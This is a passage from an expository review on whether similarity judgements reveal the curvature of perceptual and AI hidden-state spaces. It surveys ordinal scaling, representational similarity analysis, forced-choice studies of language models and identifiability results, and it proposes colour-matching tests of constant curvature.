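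*Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, 2025) shows how to check for symmetry without numerical ratings. For three items x, y and z, suppose people usually find x closer to y than to z, y closer to z than to x, and z closer to x than to y. If distances were symmetric, xy would be shorter than xz, xz shorter than yz, and yz shorter than xy, which is impossible. Researchers can therefore use each triplet to check whether a symmetric distance could have produced the answers.

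### Do curved maps fit similarity judgements better?

Even consistent judgements can fit several geometries. Victor and colleagues warn that stretching distances without changing their order can alter the dimension and curvature of a map. For example, distances between points on a sphere have the same order whether they are measured along the surface or straight through the sphere. Someone who only ranks the distances would give the same answers in either case, although only the straight-line distances fit flat space.

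*Geometric analysis of perceptual spaces* (Victor and Conte, 2025) used similarity rankings to test curved maps. On each trial, a person saw a reference item and clicked on eight others in order of their similarity to it. The study covered five domains, including coloured textures and animal names, with 37 items in each. Eleven or twelve people took part per domain, for about ten hours each. Each person saw every trial five times, which showed how consistent their rankings were.

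To fit the rankings, the researchers assumed that a person compares two distances with some random error, and moved the points until the map made the observed choices as probable as possible. Simulations showed that this method could recover spaces of at least seven dimensions. Projecting the best flat map onto spherical and hyperbolic surfaces did not improve the fit. A separate experiment with 25 black-and-white textures also gave no evidence of overall curvature.

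Márton, Sartzetaki and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Evaluating Human-Machine Representational Alignment in Hyperbolic Space* that a hyperbolic map predicted human judgements better than a flat one. They fitted both maps, each with 49 dimensions, to THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three of 1,854 objects and picked the odd one out. On a held-out test set of 15,640 triplets, the hyperbolic map predicted 65.8 per cent of the choices and the flat one 64.7 per cent. The highest achievable score is about 67.3 per cent, because people sometimes disagree.

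| | Ranking study | Odd-one-out study |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 37 in each of five domains | 1,854 objects |
| Maps | One for each person | One for everyone |
| Dimensions | 2 to 7 | 49 |
| Curved map | Best flat map projected onto a curved surface | Fitted directly in hyperbolic space |
| Flat map | Uses distances | Uses inner products |

The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because a collection of 1,854 objects can contain a much deeper hierarchy than 37 items, and a hyperbolic map might help only with the larger set. Victor and Conte's method also favours flat maps, because projecting the best flat map does not necessarily produce the best curved map.

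A more serious problem with the odd-one-out comparison is that training penalised large coordinates more heavily in the flat map than in the hyperbolic one. The penalty, which pushes most coordinates close to zero, was about 14 times as strong for the flat map (0.008 against 0.00056), so the hyperbolic map was freer to fit the data. The hyperbolic map scored 64.78 per cent on the training data, against 63.98 per cent for the flat map. On a validation set of about 450,000 triplets, its lead almost disappeared, at 64.04 per cent against 63.98 per cent.

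Márton and colleagues also found that HyCoCLIP, a vision–language model built in hyperbolic space, matched human choices slightly better than CLIP on the larger sets. Curvature can't explain the difference, because distances in HyCoCLIP are almost the same as in flat space.

Other work on these objects points towards hyperbolic space. *A Geometric Framework for Testing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Structure* (Chen, Stier and colleagues, 2026) cites a preprint by Lee and colleagues that reports hyperbolic-like curvature in human similarity judgements. Chen's team made flat and hyperbolic maps of brain activity recorded while people looked at THINGS images. The hyperbolic maps had lower stress in nearly all brain regions, but both kinds preserved the order of the distances about equally well. Lower stress alone is weak evidence for curvature, as Wang and Smith's flat networks showed.

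### Matching one figure in two places

A fitted map also depends on the question people answer. Victor and Conte asked five people to compare the same textures by brightness instead of overall similarity. In the resulting maps, the brightness direction became longer and another direction became shorter, though the maps did not collapse to a single line. Using barely visible differences between textures gave a third arrangement, with different angles. An experimenter comparing the curvature in two regions therefore has to use the same question, wording and surroundings in both.

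Matching tasks can then test the geometry without a map. Ennis and Zaidi (2019), in *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, had people choose the colour midway between two others. They relied on a theorem of Varignon, which states that the midpoints of the four sides of any flat quadrilateral form a parallelogram. They found that the geometry of colour depended on the mental representation that people used to judge similarity. This is a test of flatness, and a perfect sphere would generally fail it too. Testing constancy requires the same figure in two places, as in Foley's experiment. With colours, for a person or a model, it could work as follows:

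1. Choose one pair of colours as a standard difference.
2. Find three reds that differ from one another by exactly the standard, and three greens that do the same.
3. In each triangle, find the midpoint of one side, which is the colour equally different from both ends and as close to them as possible.
4. Ask whether the difference between the midpoint and the opposite corner is larger among the reds or among the greens.

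Constant curvature requires the two differences in step 4 to be equal. The test needs no numerical ratings, because equal distances remain equal under any stretching that preserves their order. It can therefore check whether K is constant without finding its value. This works only if the stretching is the same for reds and greens. The triangles should also cover planes that include lightness and saturation.

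The experimenter also needs to model how the subject responds. Showing each comparison in both orders reveals any preference for the first or second option, and repeating it shows how much the answers vary. In the earlier triangle with sides of 1.57, changing K from −1 to 0 lengthens the median by only 9 per cent. If the subject can't reliably detect a difference of that size, getting the same answers for reds and greens is not evidence that the curvature is the same.

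## What do a model's similarity judgements reveal about its hidden states?

Experimenters can ask an AI model almost the same questions psychologists ask people, such as how alike two pictures are or which of three objects is the odd one out. They can then draw a map of similarities from the answers. With a model, they can also read the hidden states behind the answers and check the map against them. Most studies have skipped that check and compared the model's map with one drawn from people's answers.

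### A map of rocks

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types. They asked vision–language models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. They turned the ratings into maps using non-metric multidimensional scaling, which uses only the order of the ratings and places more similar rocks closer together as far as possible. They gave each map eight dimensions to match an earlier map made from human ratings of the same rocks. Seven of the human map's dimensions correspond to attributes that people had also rated separately, such as lightness, grain size and shininess. The eighth seems to concern shape.

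A map of this kind has no natural orientation, so the researchers used Procrustes analysis to rotate, shift and stretch each model's map to fit the human dimensions as closely as possible. They then correlated the coordinates. They also used each map to predict how people had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories, with a formula that tends to assign a rock to the category whose known examples are nearest.

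| Source of the map | Lightness | Red–green hue | Mean of eight dimensions | Variation in human sorting explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ratings | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o, ratings | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 89.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, ratings | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ratings | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 74.4% |
| CLIP, internal vectors | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 72.9% |
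| ResNet-50, internal vectors | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 55.0% |
| People, ratings | – | – | – | 83.5% |

The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted human sorting better than the map from people's ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings contain less noise than people's, which is plausible, since most pairs had only one or two human ratings.

CLIP and the image classifier ResNet-50 gave no ratings, so their maps come from distances between internal vectors. The table therefore shows ratings from four models and internal distances from two others. Sanders and colleagues suggest why the two measures could differ even within one model. A network that sees both rocks at once can compare them directly, whereas CLIP encodes each picture separately. If they are right, a judged difference results from further computation and need not equal the distance between two stored vectors.

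### Flat by default

The rock maps are flat because non-metric scaling, like classical scaling, places its points in Euclidean space (*Neuc-MDS*, 2024). *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) also uses straight-line distances, in three dimensions, to fit judgements about which of two words is more like a third.

Methods for mapping similarities in curved space have existed for years. *Multidimensional Scaling in the Poincare Disk* (2011) draws maps in the hyperbolic plane and cites an earlier algorithm for spaces of constant curvature. *Bayesian Hyperbolic Multidimensional Scaling* (2022) estimates the curvature, K, by fitting a map at many values of K and choosing the value that gives the lowest stress. In its simulations, this worked better than the eigenvalue method of Lubold and colleagues. Methods for making spherical maps from rank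 order are less developed, and *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) aims to supply their basic theory.

Extra dimensions in a flat map can hide curvature. When Sanders and colleagues used ten dimensions instead of eight for GPT-4o's map, its match with human red–green hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. They conclude that the model's information about hue was spread over the extra dimensions. They are probably right, but only a comparison with curved maps could rule out curvature as a partial cause. The stretching in the alignment step can also distort curvature, as it could in the maps of world cities.

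Rating scales can also distort similarity judgements. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) notes that a scale with fixed ends compresses large values and that a model shown many items in one prompt may spread its ratings over the whole range, but it has not directly tested either possible artefact. Non-metric scaling can handle compression as long as the ratings keep their order. GPT-4o's ratings bunched at the low end until a second prompt encouraged it to use the middle of the scale, yet the two prompts gave nearly identical maps. However, if many pairs receive the same lowest rating, the ratings no longer show how those pairs are ordered.

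### Agreement with people

Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, had models rate how related 67 object names were, two at a time. GPT-5-mini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the average ratings of eight people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.77. Agreement was weaker for pairs from different categories, such as a cow and a phone, which the best models tended to rate near zero. These pairs are the farthest apart, and curvature has its largest effect over long distances.

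The answers also depended on how the researchers presented the objects. GPT-5-mini's ratings of words correlated at only 0.48 with its ratings of one set of pictures of the same objects, and at 0.63 with its ratings of another set. So one model's judgements can imply at least two different geometries for the same objects.

The result for smell is weaker. In *Odor Maps from the LLM-Derived Similarity Scores*, Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to compare 160 odorants by name and found a correlation of 0.33 with distances from a human smell panel. The two-dimensional map still placed chemically related substances near each other, so a map can look orderly even when the distances behind it agree only loosely with human judgements.

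None of these correlations shows whether a model's answers match its hidden states. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes a small test of this. Its main study collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from each of two older systems, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, about the same 1,854 THINGS objects that people had judged. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini pictures. They then fitted each set of choices with 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related". These dimensions predicted 57 per cent of GPT-3.5's held-out choices and 63 per cent of Gemini's, compared with a third by chance.

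Nobody outside the companies can read the hidden states of those two systems, so Du and colleagues tested open models on 48 of the objects. They compared the similarities derived from the models' choices with cosine distances between the models' internal features.

| Correlation between | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and internal features | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Choices and people | 0.51 | 0.70 |
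| Internal features and people | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL's choices resembled people's choices far more than they resembled the distances between its own hidden states. A model trained on human writing and pictures can learn what people would answer without storing the objects in a matching arrangement. The sample is small, with 48 objects and two models, but it shows that a human-like map of a model's choices doesn't guarantee that its hidden states are arranged the same way.

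### Correlating two tables

All of these comparisons use representational similarity analysis (RSA), or something close to it. The difficulty it solves is that a list of 4,096 numbers and a set of answers have no coordinates in common. RSA compares only the relations among items:

1. Measure the similarity of every pair of items in one system, which gives a table.
2. Do the same in the other system, with any measure that suits it.
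3. Write each table as a list with one number per pair, in the same order, and correlate the lists.

Suppose the hidden-state similarities of cat–dog, cat–car and dog–car are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, and the similarities from a model's answers are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The values differ, but they rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.99. RSA ignores the overall level and scale of each set of similarities. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) give a reason for comparing similarities rather than the vectors themselves. Training starts from random vectors, so the direction of the vector for "cat" means nothing by itself, and the information lies in its relations to the other vectors.

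### Eight models and 5,000 nouns

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of models' answers with their hidden states. They ran more than 17.5 million trials of two kinds on eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns.

In the forced-choice task, the model read a cue word and 16 candidates and had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and split them into groups, so that each noun appeared as a candidate exactly once over 313 trials. In the free-association task, the model read only the cue and produced five words of its own. The researchers repeated this 126 times per cue with some randomness in the sampling, which gave about as many responses as the forced-choice task.

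They recorded the answers in a table with one row per cue and one column per response, and gave less weight to words that a model picked for almost every cue. Two cues counted as similar if their rows pointed in similar directions. "Doctor" and "nurse" are similar by this measure if the model picks the same responses for both, such as "hospital", even if it never picks one for the other.

The researchers recorded each noun's hidden state at every layer in four settings: averaged over 50 ordinary sentences, in a question about the word's meaning, and in the instructions for each of the two tasks. Hidden states tend to share a common direction that makes them all look alike, so the researchers subtracted the average vector of all the nouns before calculating cosine similarities.

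They compared the hidden-state table with the two tables of answers and with three other references: FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors; BERT, an early transformer; and a "consensus", the average hidden-state similarity across all layers of the other seven models. The overlap columns give the share of a word's nearest neighbours in the hidden states that are also among its nearest neighbours in the reference.

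| Reference | Mean correlation | Overlap, 5 neighbours | Overlap, 200 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' consensus | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.18 | below 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0.43 corresponds to about 18 per cent shared variation, and 0.74 to about 55 per cent. The neighbour overlaps are far above the levels expected by chance, which are 0.001 for five neighbours and 0.04 for 200. But an overlap of 0.20 means that, on average, only one of a word's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states is also among its five nearest in the answers.

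The consensus of seven other models' hidden states predicts a model's hidden states much better than the model's own answers do. The consensus has an unfair advantage, since it is built from hidden states and the answers are only words. Ramidi and Scharp also warn against reading too much into such agreement, because it may reflect the methods that produce the vectors or the conditions under which people produced all the training data.

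Do the answers then add anything specific to the model? Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a formula on 80 per cent of the words that predicted hidden-state similarity from the references, and tested it on pairs of the remaining words. With FastText, BERT and the consensus, it explained 56.9 per cent of the variance. Adding both kinds of answers raised this to 58.7 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from forced choice, which added 2.2 points on its own, against 0.2 for free association. (Extra predictors can slightly worsen predictions for unseen words, so the gains need not add up.)

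The gain from forced choice is small and uneven. One of the 32 combinations of model and setting, Gemma 2 9B with averaged sentences, gained 15.9 points, roughly a quarter of the total gain. When the researchers did not subtract the average vector first, forced choice added only 0.4 points.

A simple classifier could also identify which of the eight models had produced a cue's forced-choice similarities in 99.96 per cent of cases, compared with 58.7 per cent for free association and 12.5 per cent by chance. But a model's answering habits, such as a preference for words early in a list, can also make it recognisable, and these habits may have nothing to do with how it stores nouns. The experiment presented each candidate with each cue only once, in one position, so such a preference cannot be averaged out.

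### Why forced choice recovers more

Free association leaves gaps in the table. A model typically gave about 22 different associates per cue, out of about 18,600 that it used across all cues. If it had drawn them evenly at random, only about one pair of cues in 40 would share any. Real associates overlap more, but many pairs of cues still share none. If "violin" has no associates in common with either "drum" or "tax", the method scores it as equally close to both.

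In forced choice, every cue has about 610 picks from the same 5,000 nouns. Two random cues would share about 74 picks, which is enough overlap to grade similarity finely, even among distantly related words. The task also makes the model compare options it might never have produced unprompted. Compressing the free-association table to a few hundred dimensions, which fills in some of its gaps, improved its match with the hidden states. Compressing the forced-choice table did little, as one would expect if sparse data were weakening the free-association match.

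The advantage of forced choice was largest for abstract nouns, such as words for thoughts and feelings, and smaller for words for plants, animals and food. Forced choice also matched the hidden states better for more frequent words, with the match rising from 0.37 for the rarest third of the nouns to 0.47 for the most common third.

### Which hidden states?

How closely forced choice matched the hidden states depended on the layer and the prompt. When the prompt focused on a single word, the match was best about 30 per cent of the way through the network. When the researchers averaged a word's hidden states over 50 sentences, the best match came at about 72 per cent, and the mean correlation was 0.35, down from as much as 0.46. Schiekiera and colleagues explain that ordinary sentences mix a word's different senses and topics, which dilutes the information about the word itself. Across models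 and settings, the mean correlation ranged from 0.08 for Qwen2.5 7B with averaged sentences to 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions.

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that the choice of layer, how a model splits words into tokens and how researchers define a category can each substantially change the measured similarities. Researchers who report only the best layer have in effect chosen the geometry that suits their answers.

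The study relates a model's choices to its hidden state at the cue. These models process text from left to right, and the candidates come after the cue, so this state is the same whichever candidates follow. The comparison takes place later, at the candidates and at the end of the prompt, and the steps in between may also account for part of the mismatch.

### What a correlation says about curvature

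A correlation of 0.43 is good evidence that words a model treats as alike tend to lie closer together in its hidden states. It provides almost no information about curvature, and neither would a much higher correlation. For example, if points are spread evenly over a sphere, the distances between them along the surface and the straight-line distances have a correlation of 0.98 and a rank correlation of exactly 1, even though only the surface distances show the sphere's curvature.

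A low correlation is equally uninformative about curvature, because relabelling the items in one table destroys the correlation but leaves the curvature unchanged. RSA measures whether the same items are close together in both systems, but the curvature of the space doesn't depend on which items are where.

The forced-choice study is also limited because both of its main tables consist of cosines between vectors, which correspond to straight-line distances and so cannot reveal curvature. The raw answers are more useful because each shows that a cue is closer to two words than to 14 others, which gives 28 comparisons per trial and about 44 million per model. Schiekiera and colleagues have released the data, so other researchers could fit flat, spherical and hyperbolic maps to these comparisons and score them on held-out trials.

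Even then, a map fitted to the model's answers would be weak evidence about its hidden states. When four out of five near neighbours differ between the two, a word halfway between two others in the answers will often not be halfway between them in the hidden states, and estimates of curvature depend on that kind of detail.

### A matching test for a model

No published study appears to have run a matching test of constant curvature on an AI model. Tabaghi and colleagues' ordinal test would be feasible, since sorting the 190 pairs among 20 items takes at least about 1,170 comparisons, which a model can answer quickly. But that test assumes the curvature is constant and tests for its sign. The matching test with reds and greens checks whether the curvature is constant, and an experimenter could adapt it to a model as follows.

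Plain colour patches, shown as images to an open vision–language model, are suitable stimuli because they can vary in three independent ways and in steps as fine as the image format allows. Nouns are unsuitable because there may be no noun at the point where a match should fall. Written colour codes would be a poor substitute for the patches, since a model could answer by doing arithmetic on the digits.

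In a matching question, the experimenter shows two pairs of patches and asks which pair differs more, changing one patch in small steps from trial to trial. *Artificial mental phenomena* (2019) adapted this method to AI models, using blends of two cues in different proportions and fitting a smooth curve to the choices. The match is where the curve crosses 50 per cent, and a steeper curve means a more precise match. Repeating an identical question adds little if the model always gives the same answer, so the repetitions have to vary the wording, the order of the pairs and the position of each patch.

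**The figure.** The midpoints in the test with reds and greens are hard to locate. In a flat triangle with equal sides, moving the midpoint of one side off the line by an eighth of the side's length makes it only 3 per cent farther from the two ends, which a model might not detect. The distance to the opposite corner can change by 14 per cent. A figure built entirely from equal differences avoids this:

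1. Choose one pair of colours as the standard difference.
2. Find three colours x, y and z that all differ from one another by the standard.
3. Find the two colours p and q, one on each side of the triangle, that differ by the standard from all three.
4. Build the same figure around other starting colours, and at several orientations around each.
5. Ask whether p and q differ more in one figure than in another.

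If the standard is 1.57, the distance between p and q is 2.35 in hyperbolic space (K = −1), 2.57 in flat space and 3.14 on a sphere (K = 1). If this distance differed reliably between reds and greens, or between orientations, that would be evidence against constant curvature.

For a closure check, the experimenter can keep y and z fixed and continue round them, each time finding a new colour that differs by the standard from y, z and the previous colour. The sequence starts p, x, q. In flat space, five steps cover 353 degrees and end just short of p. With the same standard as before, four steps close the ring exactly on the sphere, and five steps leave a gap of about 33 degrees in the hyperbolic space. The gap indicates the sign of the curvature, and it should be the same everywhere if the curvature is constant.

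Retracing the steps from the last colour should lead back to p, whatever the curvature. If it doesn't, either the matches are too noisy or the answers do not behave like distances, and there is no curvature to estimate.

The test needs high precision because, when K is negative, the distance from p to q changes about as little as the median does in the midpoint test. A larger standard would increase the effect, but the figures must stay within the range of colours a screen can show. The experimenter should therefore run the full procedure on simulated subjects with the same amount of noise, some with constant curvature and some without, and report the smallest variation in curvature it would have detected. Cost is less of an obstacle than with human subjects.

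The experimenter then records the hidden states for the same patches, each shown alone, and tests whether pairs that the model judged equally different are also equally far apart in its hidden states. This is a stricter test than RSA. The result may differ for straight-line distances, distances along the surface and distances based on outputs, so each needs its own test. Colour makes it practical to measure distances along the surface, because 20 steps in each of three directions give 8,000 patches, which is far denser than any list of words. The experimenter has to fix the layer in advance or choose it with a separate set of colours.

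If the judged matches are also matches in one of these internal distances, the experimenter can measure the distance from p to q inside the model and see whether it varies from place to place as the judgements do. Otherwise, the judgements may still have a constant curvature, but that curvature would not describe that set of hidden states. Qwen2-VL's choices about objects suggest that such a mismatch could easily happen, since a model may have learned from people how different two colours are supposed to look.

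## What can judgements never settle about internal geometry?

Even if a model answered the matching test consistently throughout and its judgements had the same curvature everywhere, its hidden states could have a different shape. The experimenter doesn't know how the model turns distances into answers, and a model with a different internal arrangement could give the same judgements. One can even reshape a model's hidden states without changing any of its outputs, and no number of trials could detect the change.

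### The same ranking from arcs and chords

On a sphere of radius 1, an arc of length t has a chord of length 2 sin(t/2), which increases with t. If one subject compares colours by arc length and another by chord length, they will therefore always agree about which of two pairs is closer, even though only the chord lengths match straight-line distances in flat space.

The problem goes beyond spheres. *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) notes that any ranking of the distances among n items fits a flat space of n − 2 dimensions, so rankings of the distances among 20 colours can never rule out a flat space of 18 dimensions. A simple construction shows why about that many dimensions are enough. If n points are all equally far apart, they fit in a flat space of n − 1 dimensions, and they still fit after each distance is changed by a tiny amount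 to produce the required order.

A limit on the number of dimensions makes rankings much more informative. Suppose a subject finds four colours equally different from one another. In flat three-dimensional space, they could be the corners of a regular tetrahedron. But if the experimenter varied the colours in only two ways and has good reason to think that the subject's space is two-dimensional, the experimenter can rule out a flat space. At most three points on a plane can be equally far apart. The same limit applies to the hyperbolic plane, but four points on a sphere can be equally far apart.

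A dense set of items also helps. In *Recovering metric from full ordinal information*, Le Gouic (2015) proves that if every two points in a space have a midpoint, half the full distance from each, then the ranking of all distances determines the distances themselves, apart from the unit of length. Comparisons are enough to find the midpoint, because it is the point whose distance to the farther of the two ends is smallest. Repeated halving then produces a ruler, which can be used to measure every other distance by comparison.

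Arcs on a sphere meet Le Gouic's condition, but chords do not, because their midpoints lie inside the sphere. With enough colours, the method would therefore recover the arcs even from the subject who judges by chord, and would find the curvature of the surface the colours lie on.

The number of items needed may be very large. If the longest distance is 1 and every point of the space is within h of a tested item, Le Gouic's bound on the error is about 69h(1 − log h). Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires an h of about 0.00015. For a ball-shaped space of colours, that would take tens of billions of items, but a standard screen can show only 16.8 million colours. The bound covers the worst case, so a real experiment might do far better, though this isn't guaranteed.

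Two other theorems assume the kind of space in advance, so neither helps an experimenter choose between a flat map and a spherical one. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, shows that comparisons recover the arrangement of points in flat space increasingly accurately as the number of points grows, though not their overall position, orientation or size. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* proves a similar result for points on a sphere of known dimension.

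### Using the errors

Subjects make more mistakes when two distances are nearly equal, so error rates contain information that a ranking lacks. For example, four colours A, B, C and D could lie on one great circle, with B, C and D at 45, 90 and 180 degrees from A. The experimenter asks whether C or B is farther from A, and then whether D or C is.

If errors depend on the difference between the two distances, the experiment could distinguish a subject who judges by arc from one who judges by chord. For the arc subject, the differences are 0.79 for C–B and 1.57 for D–C, so the D–C question is much easier. For the chord subject, they are 0.65 and 0.59, so the D–C question is slightly harder.

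But errors might depend on the ratio of the distances instead, as they often do when people compare weights or brightnesses. Both ratios are 2 when distances are measured by arc, so the questions would be equally hard. A subject who finds them about equally hard could be using arcs and ratios, or chords and differences. To tell which, the experimenter has to establish independently whether errors depend on ratios or differences, using items whose distances are already known. This is difficult with a model because its internal distances are what the experiment is meant to discover.

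### Reshaping the hidden states

Park and colleagues showed that multiplying a model's last hidden states by an invertible matrix doesn't change its outputs, as long as the matching inverse is applied to the output weights. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2) and the output weights for "red" are (3, 1), so "red" scores 3 + 2 = 5. Doubling the first coordinate of every hidden state and halving the first weight of every token gives (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), and the score is still 3 + 2 = 5.

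The model's internal geometry can change a great deal without changing its answer to any question. For example, if some of the hidden states form a sphere of radius 1, doubling one axis turns it into an ellipsoid shaped like a rugby ball. The sphere's Gaussian curvature, K, is 1 everywhere. Around the ellipsoid's waist, the surface bends with a curvature of 1 in one direction and 1/4 in the other, so K is 1/4. At the two tips, it bends with a curvature of 2 in every direction, so K is 4, sixteen times its value at the waist.

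In more than three dimensions, even the sign of K can change. Consider the surface of points

(u, v, (u² + v²)/2, (u² − v²)/2).

Gauss's equation gives the curvature at the centre as K = 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Doubling the third coordinate gives K = 4 − 1 = 3, and doubling the fourth instead gives K = 1 − 4 = −3. So the same behaviour is compatible with positive, zero or negative curvature at that point.

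### What identical outputs determine

Some properties do survive every such change. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state the main theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* If two models give the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors use all the available dimensions, then an invertible matrix converts one model's last hidden states into the other's. The theorem requires more possible outputs than dimensions. Language models easily meet this condition; GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens.

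Invertible matrices are therefore the only source of ambiguity at that layer. They preserve the number of dimensions, which points lie on a straight line or in a flat plane, and whether a curve closes into a loop, but they can change lengths, angles and curvature.

The theorem requires identical outputs, and two real models never agree exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that near-agreement, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, does not guarantee similar hidden states. KL divergence is the usual measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. They build two models whose hidden states form one cluster for each label, and arrange the clusters in a different order in each model. They then lengthen the output vectors, which makes both models nearly certain of the same label for each input. As the length grows from 3 to 18, the KL divergence falls from 0.89 to 0.0001.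 The hidden states remain almost unrelated, with a score of about 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that a matrix relates them perfectly.

They found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers with the same design but different random starting values. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one classifier and between cars and horses in the other. The two had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between their outputs was over 1.1, so they performed about equally well without producing nearly equal outputs. The networks also had to fit all their classes into two dimensions, which left each cluster few possible neighbours.

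In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues get a more positive result with a stricter measure, which compares the raw scores that models calculate before converting them into probabilities. They prove that if two models' scores are close enough, a matrix approximately relates their last hidden states. Scores are more informative because they also distinguish among very unlikely outputs, which hardly affect the KL divergence. A small KL divergence guarantees similar scores only if neither model ever gives an output a probability below some fixed minimum. Even then the guarantee is useless in practice, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the bound multiplies the divergence by at least 23 million.

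They also trained "student" networks to imitate a teacher. On an artificial dataset, students trained on the teacher's probabilities matched its 99.9 per cent accuracy, but their hidden states had a similarity to the teacher's of only 0.58, against 0.999 for students trained on its scores. On pictures of birds, a linear probe could barely recover attributes such as crest colour from the students trained on probabilities. However, the students trained on scores also matched the teacher's probabilities more closely on both datasets, so the proofs are better evidence than the experiments that the choice of measure matters.

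Similarity judgements contain far less information than a model's internal geometry, because an answer usually shows only the model's top choice. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes pairs of translation prompts that differ only in the separator, such as an arrow or a colon. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states at the separator were at least 0.7 apart in the first layer and 4.2 apart in the last. It is hard to tell whether these gaps are large without knowing the typical distance between unrelated prompts, but equal answers clearly don't require equal hidden states.

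### Can training or outputs fix the geometry?

One of two ways to recover a definite curvature is to look for conditions under which the hidden states can only rotate, reflect or shift, since these movements preserve K. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that if two trained models produce the same outputs and their later layers barely stretch or shrink distances, the earlier hidden states of one are nearly a rigid copy of the other's. They add that this condition is difficult to test.

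They also compared two training runs of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The best rigid alignment, with uniform rescaling, left an average error of 15 per cent of the diameter of the cloud of hidden states. Aligning them with an arbitrary matrix reduced the error only to 13 per cent. This small difference suggests that training tends to produce similar geometries even though the outputs do not require it. But an error of 13 to 15 per cent is too large for most curvature tests. In the triangle example, a 5 per cent error in one median shifted K by half a unit.

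The other way is to define distance by the outputs, which an invertible matrix leaves unchanged. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) does this with the Fisher–Rao distance between next-token probabilities. Picozzi compared how ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters ranked the distances between pieces of text. The average correlation between models' rankings was 0.88 for output distances, 0.62 for distances in a middle layer and 0.61 for distances in the last layer. When he stretched the hidden states at random without changing the outputs, the models' agreement on activation distances fell steadily, while their agreement on output distances stayed the same.

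Behaviour determines this geometry, but part of its curvature comes from the definition of the distance. The probabilities in any output add up to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The Fisher–Rao distance is twice the arc between two such points, and the Hellinger distance is proportional to the chord. If there were only three tokens, all possible outputs would fill an eighth of a sphere with K = 1/4 under the Fisher–Rao distance, whatever the model had learned. With a real vocabulary, a concept such as colour occupies a small surface within a sphere of many more dimensions, and the curvature of that surface can vary. This curvature is a property of the model's behaviour, but it need not match the curvature of the hidden states measured with straight lines or ordinary lengths.

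### Many models for the same choices

Suppose one model stores the days of the week on a circle and judges similarity by distance. Another stores them in seven perpendicular directions, all equally far apart, and judges similarity by counting the days between them. Both could rate Monday as closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. A map of either model's answers would be a circle, even though only the first model stores the days that way.

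Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how often choices can be traced back to the network that made them. They used 20 vision networks and 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices from THINGS:

1. For each network, fit a matrix that transforms its internal vectors so that they predict people's choices as well as possible.
2. Add enough randomness to make its choices as variable as people's.
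3. Generate artificial choices from one of the networks.
4. Fit all 20 networks to those choices from scratch, and find out which one best predicts choices about new images.

If the method works, it should pick the network that generated the choices. Guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. The method was right less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand training choices, and still less than 80 per cent of the time with 4.2 million. Adding ten more networks lowered its accuracy to about 70 per cent.

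Much of the difficulty in telling networks apart comes from the fitted matrix, which can stretch and rotate a network's vectors and so turn one network's ellipse into another's circle. Networks whose geometry changed most during the fitting to human choices were the hardest to identify. Limiting every network to 500 components did not help. Restricting the matrix to less flexible changes made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's choices. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the highest achievable accuracy, and none was significantly better than all the others.

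The mistakes also followed a pattern, with one version of CLIP often fitting the data best even when another network had generated them, so collecting more choices of the same kind may not correct the error. Avitan and Golan recommend using images for which the candidate networks predict different choices, and limiting how much fitting can change a network.

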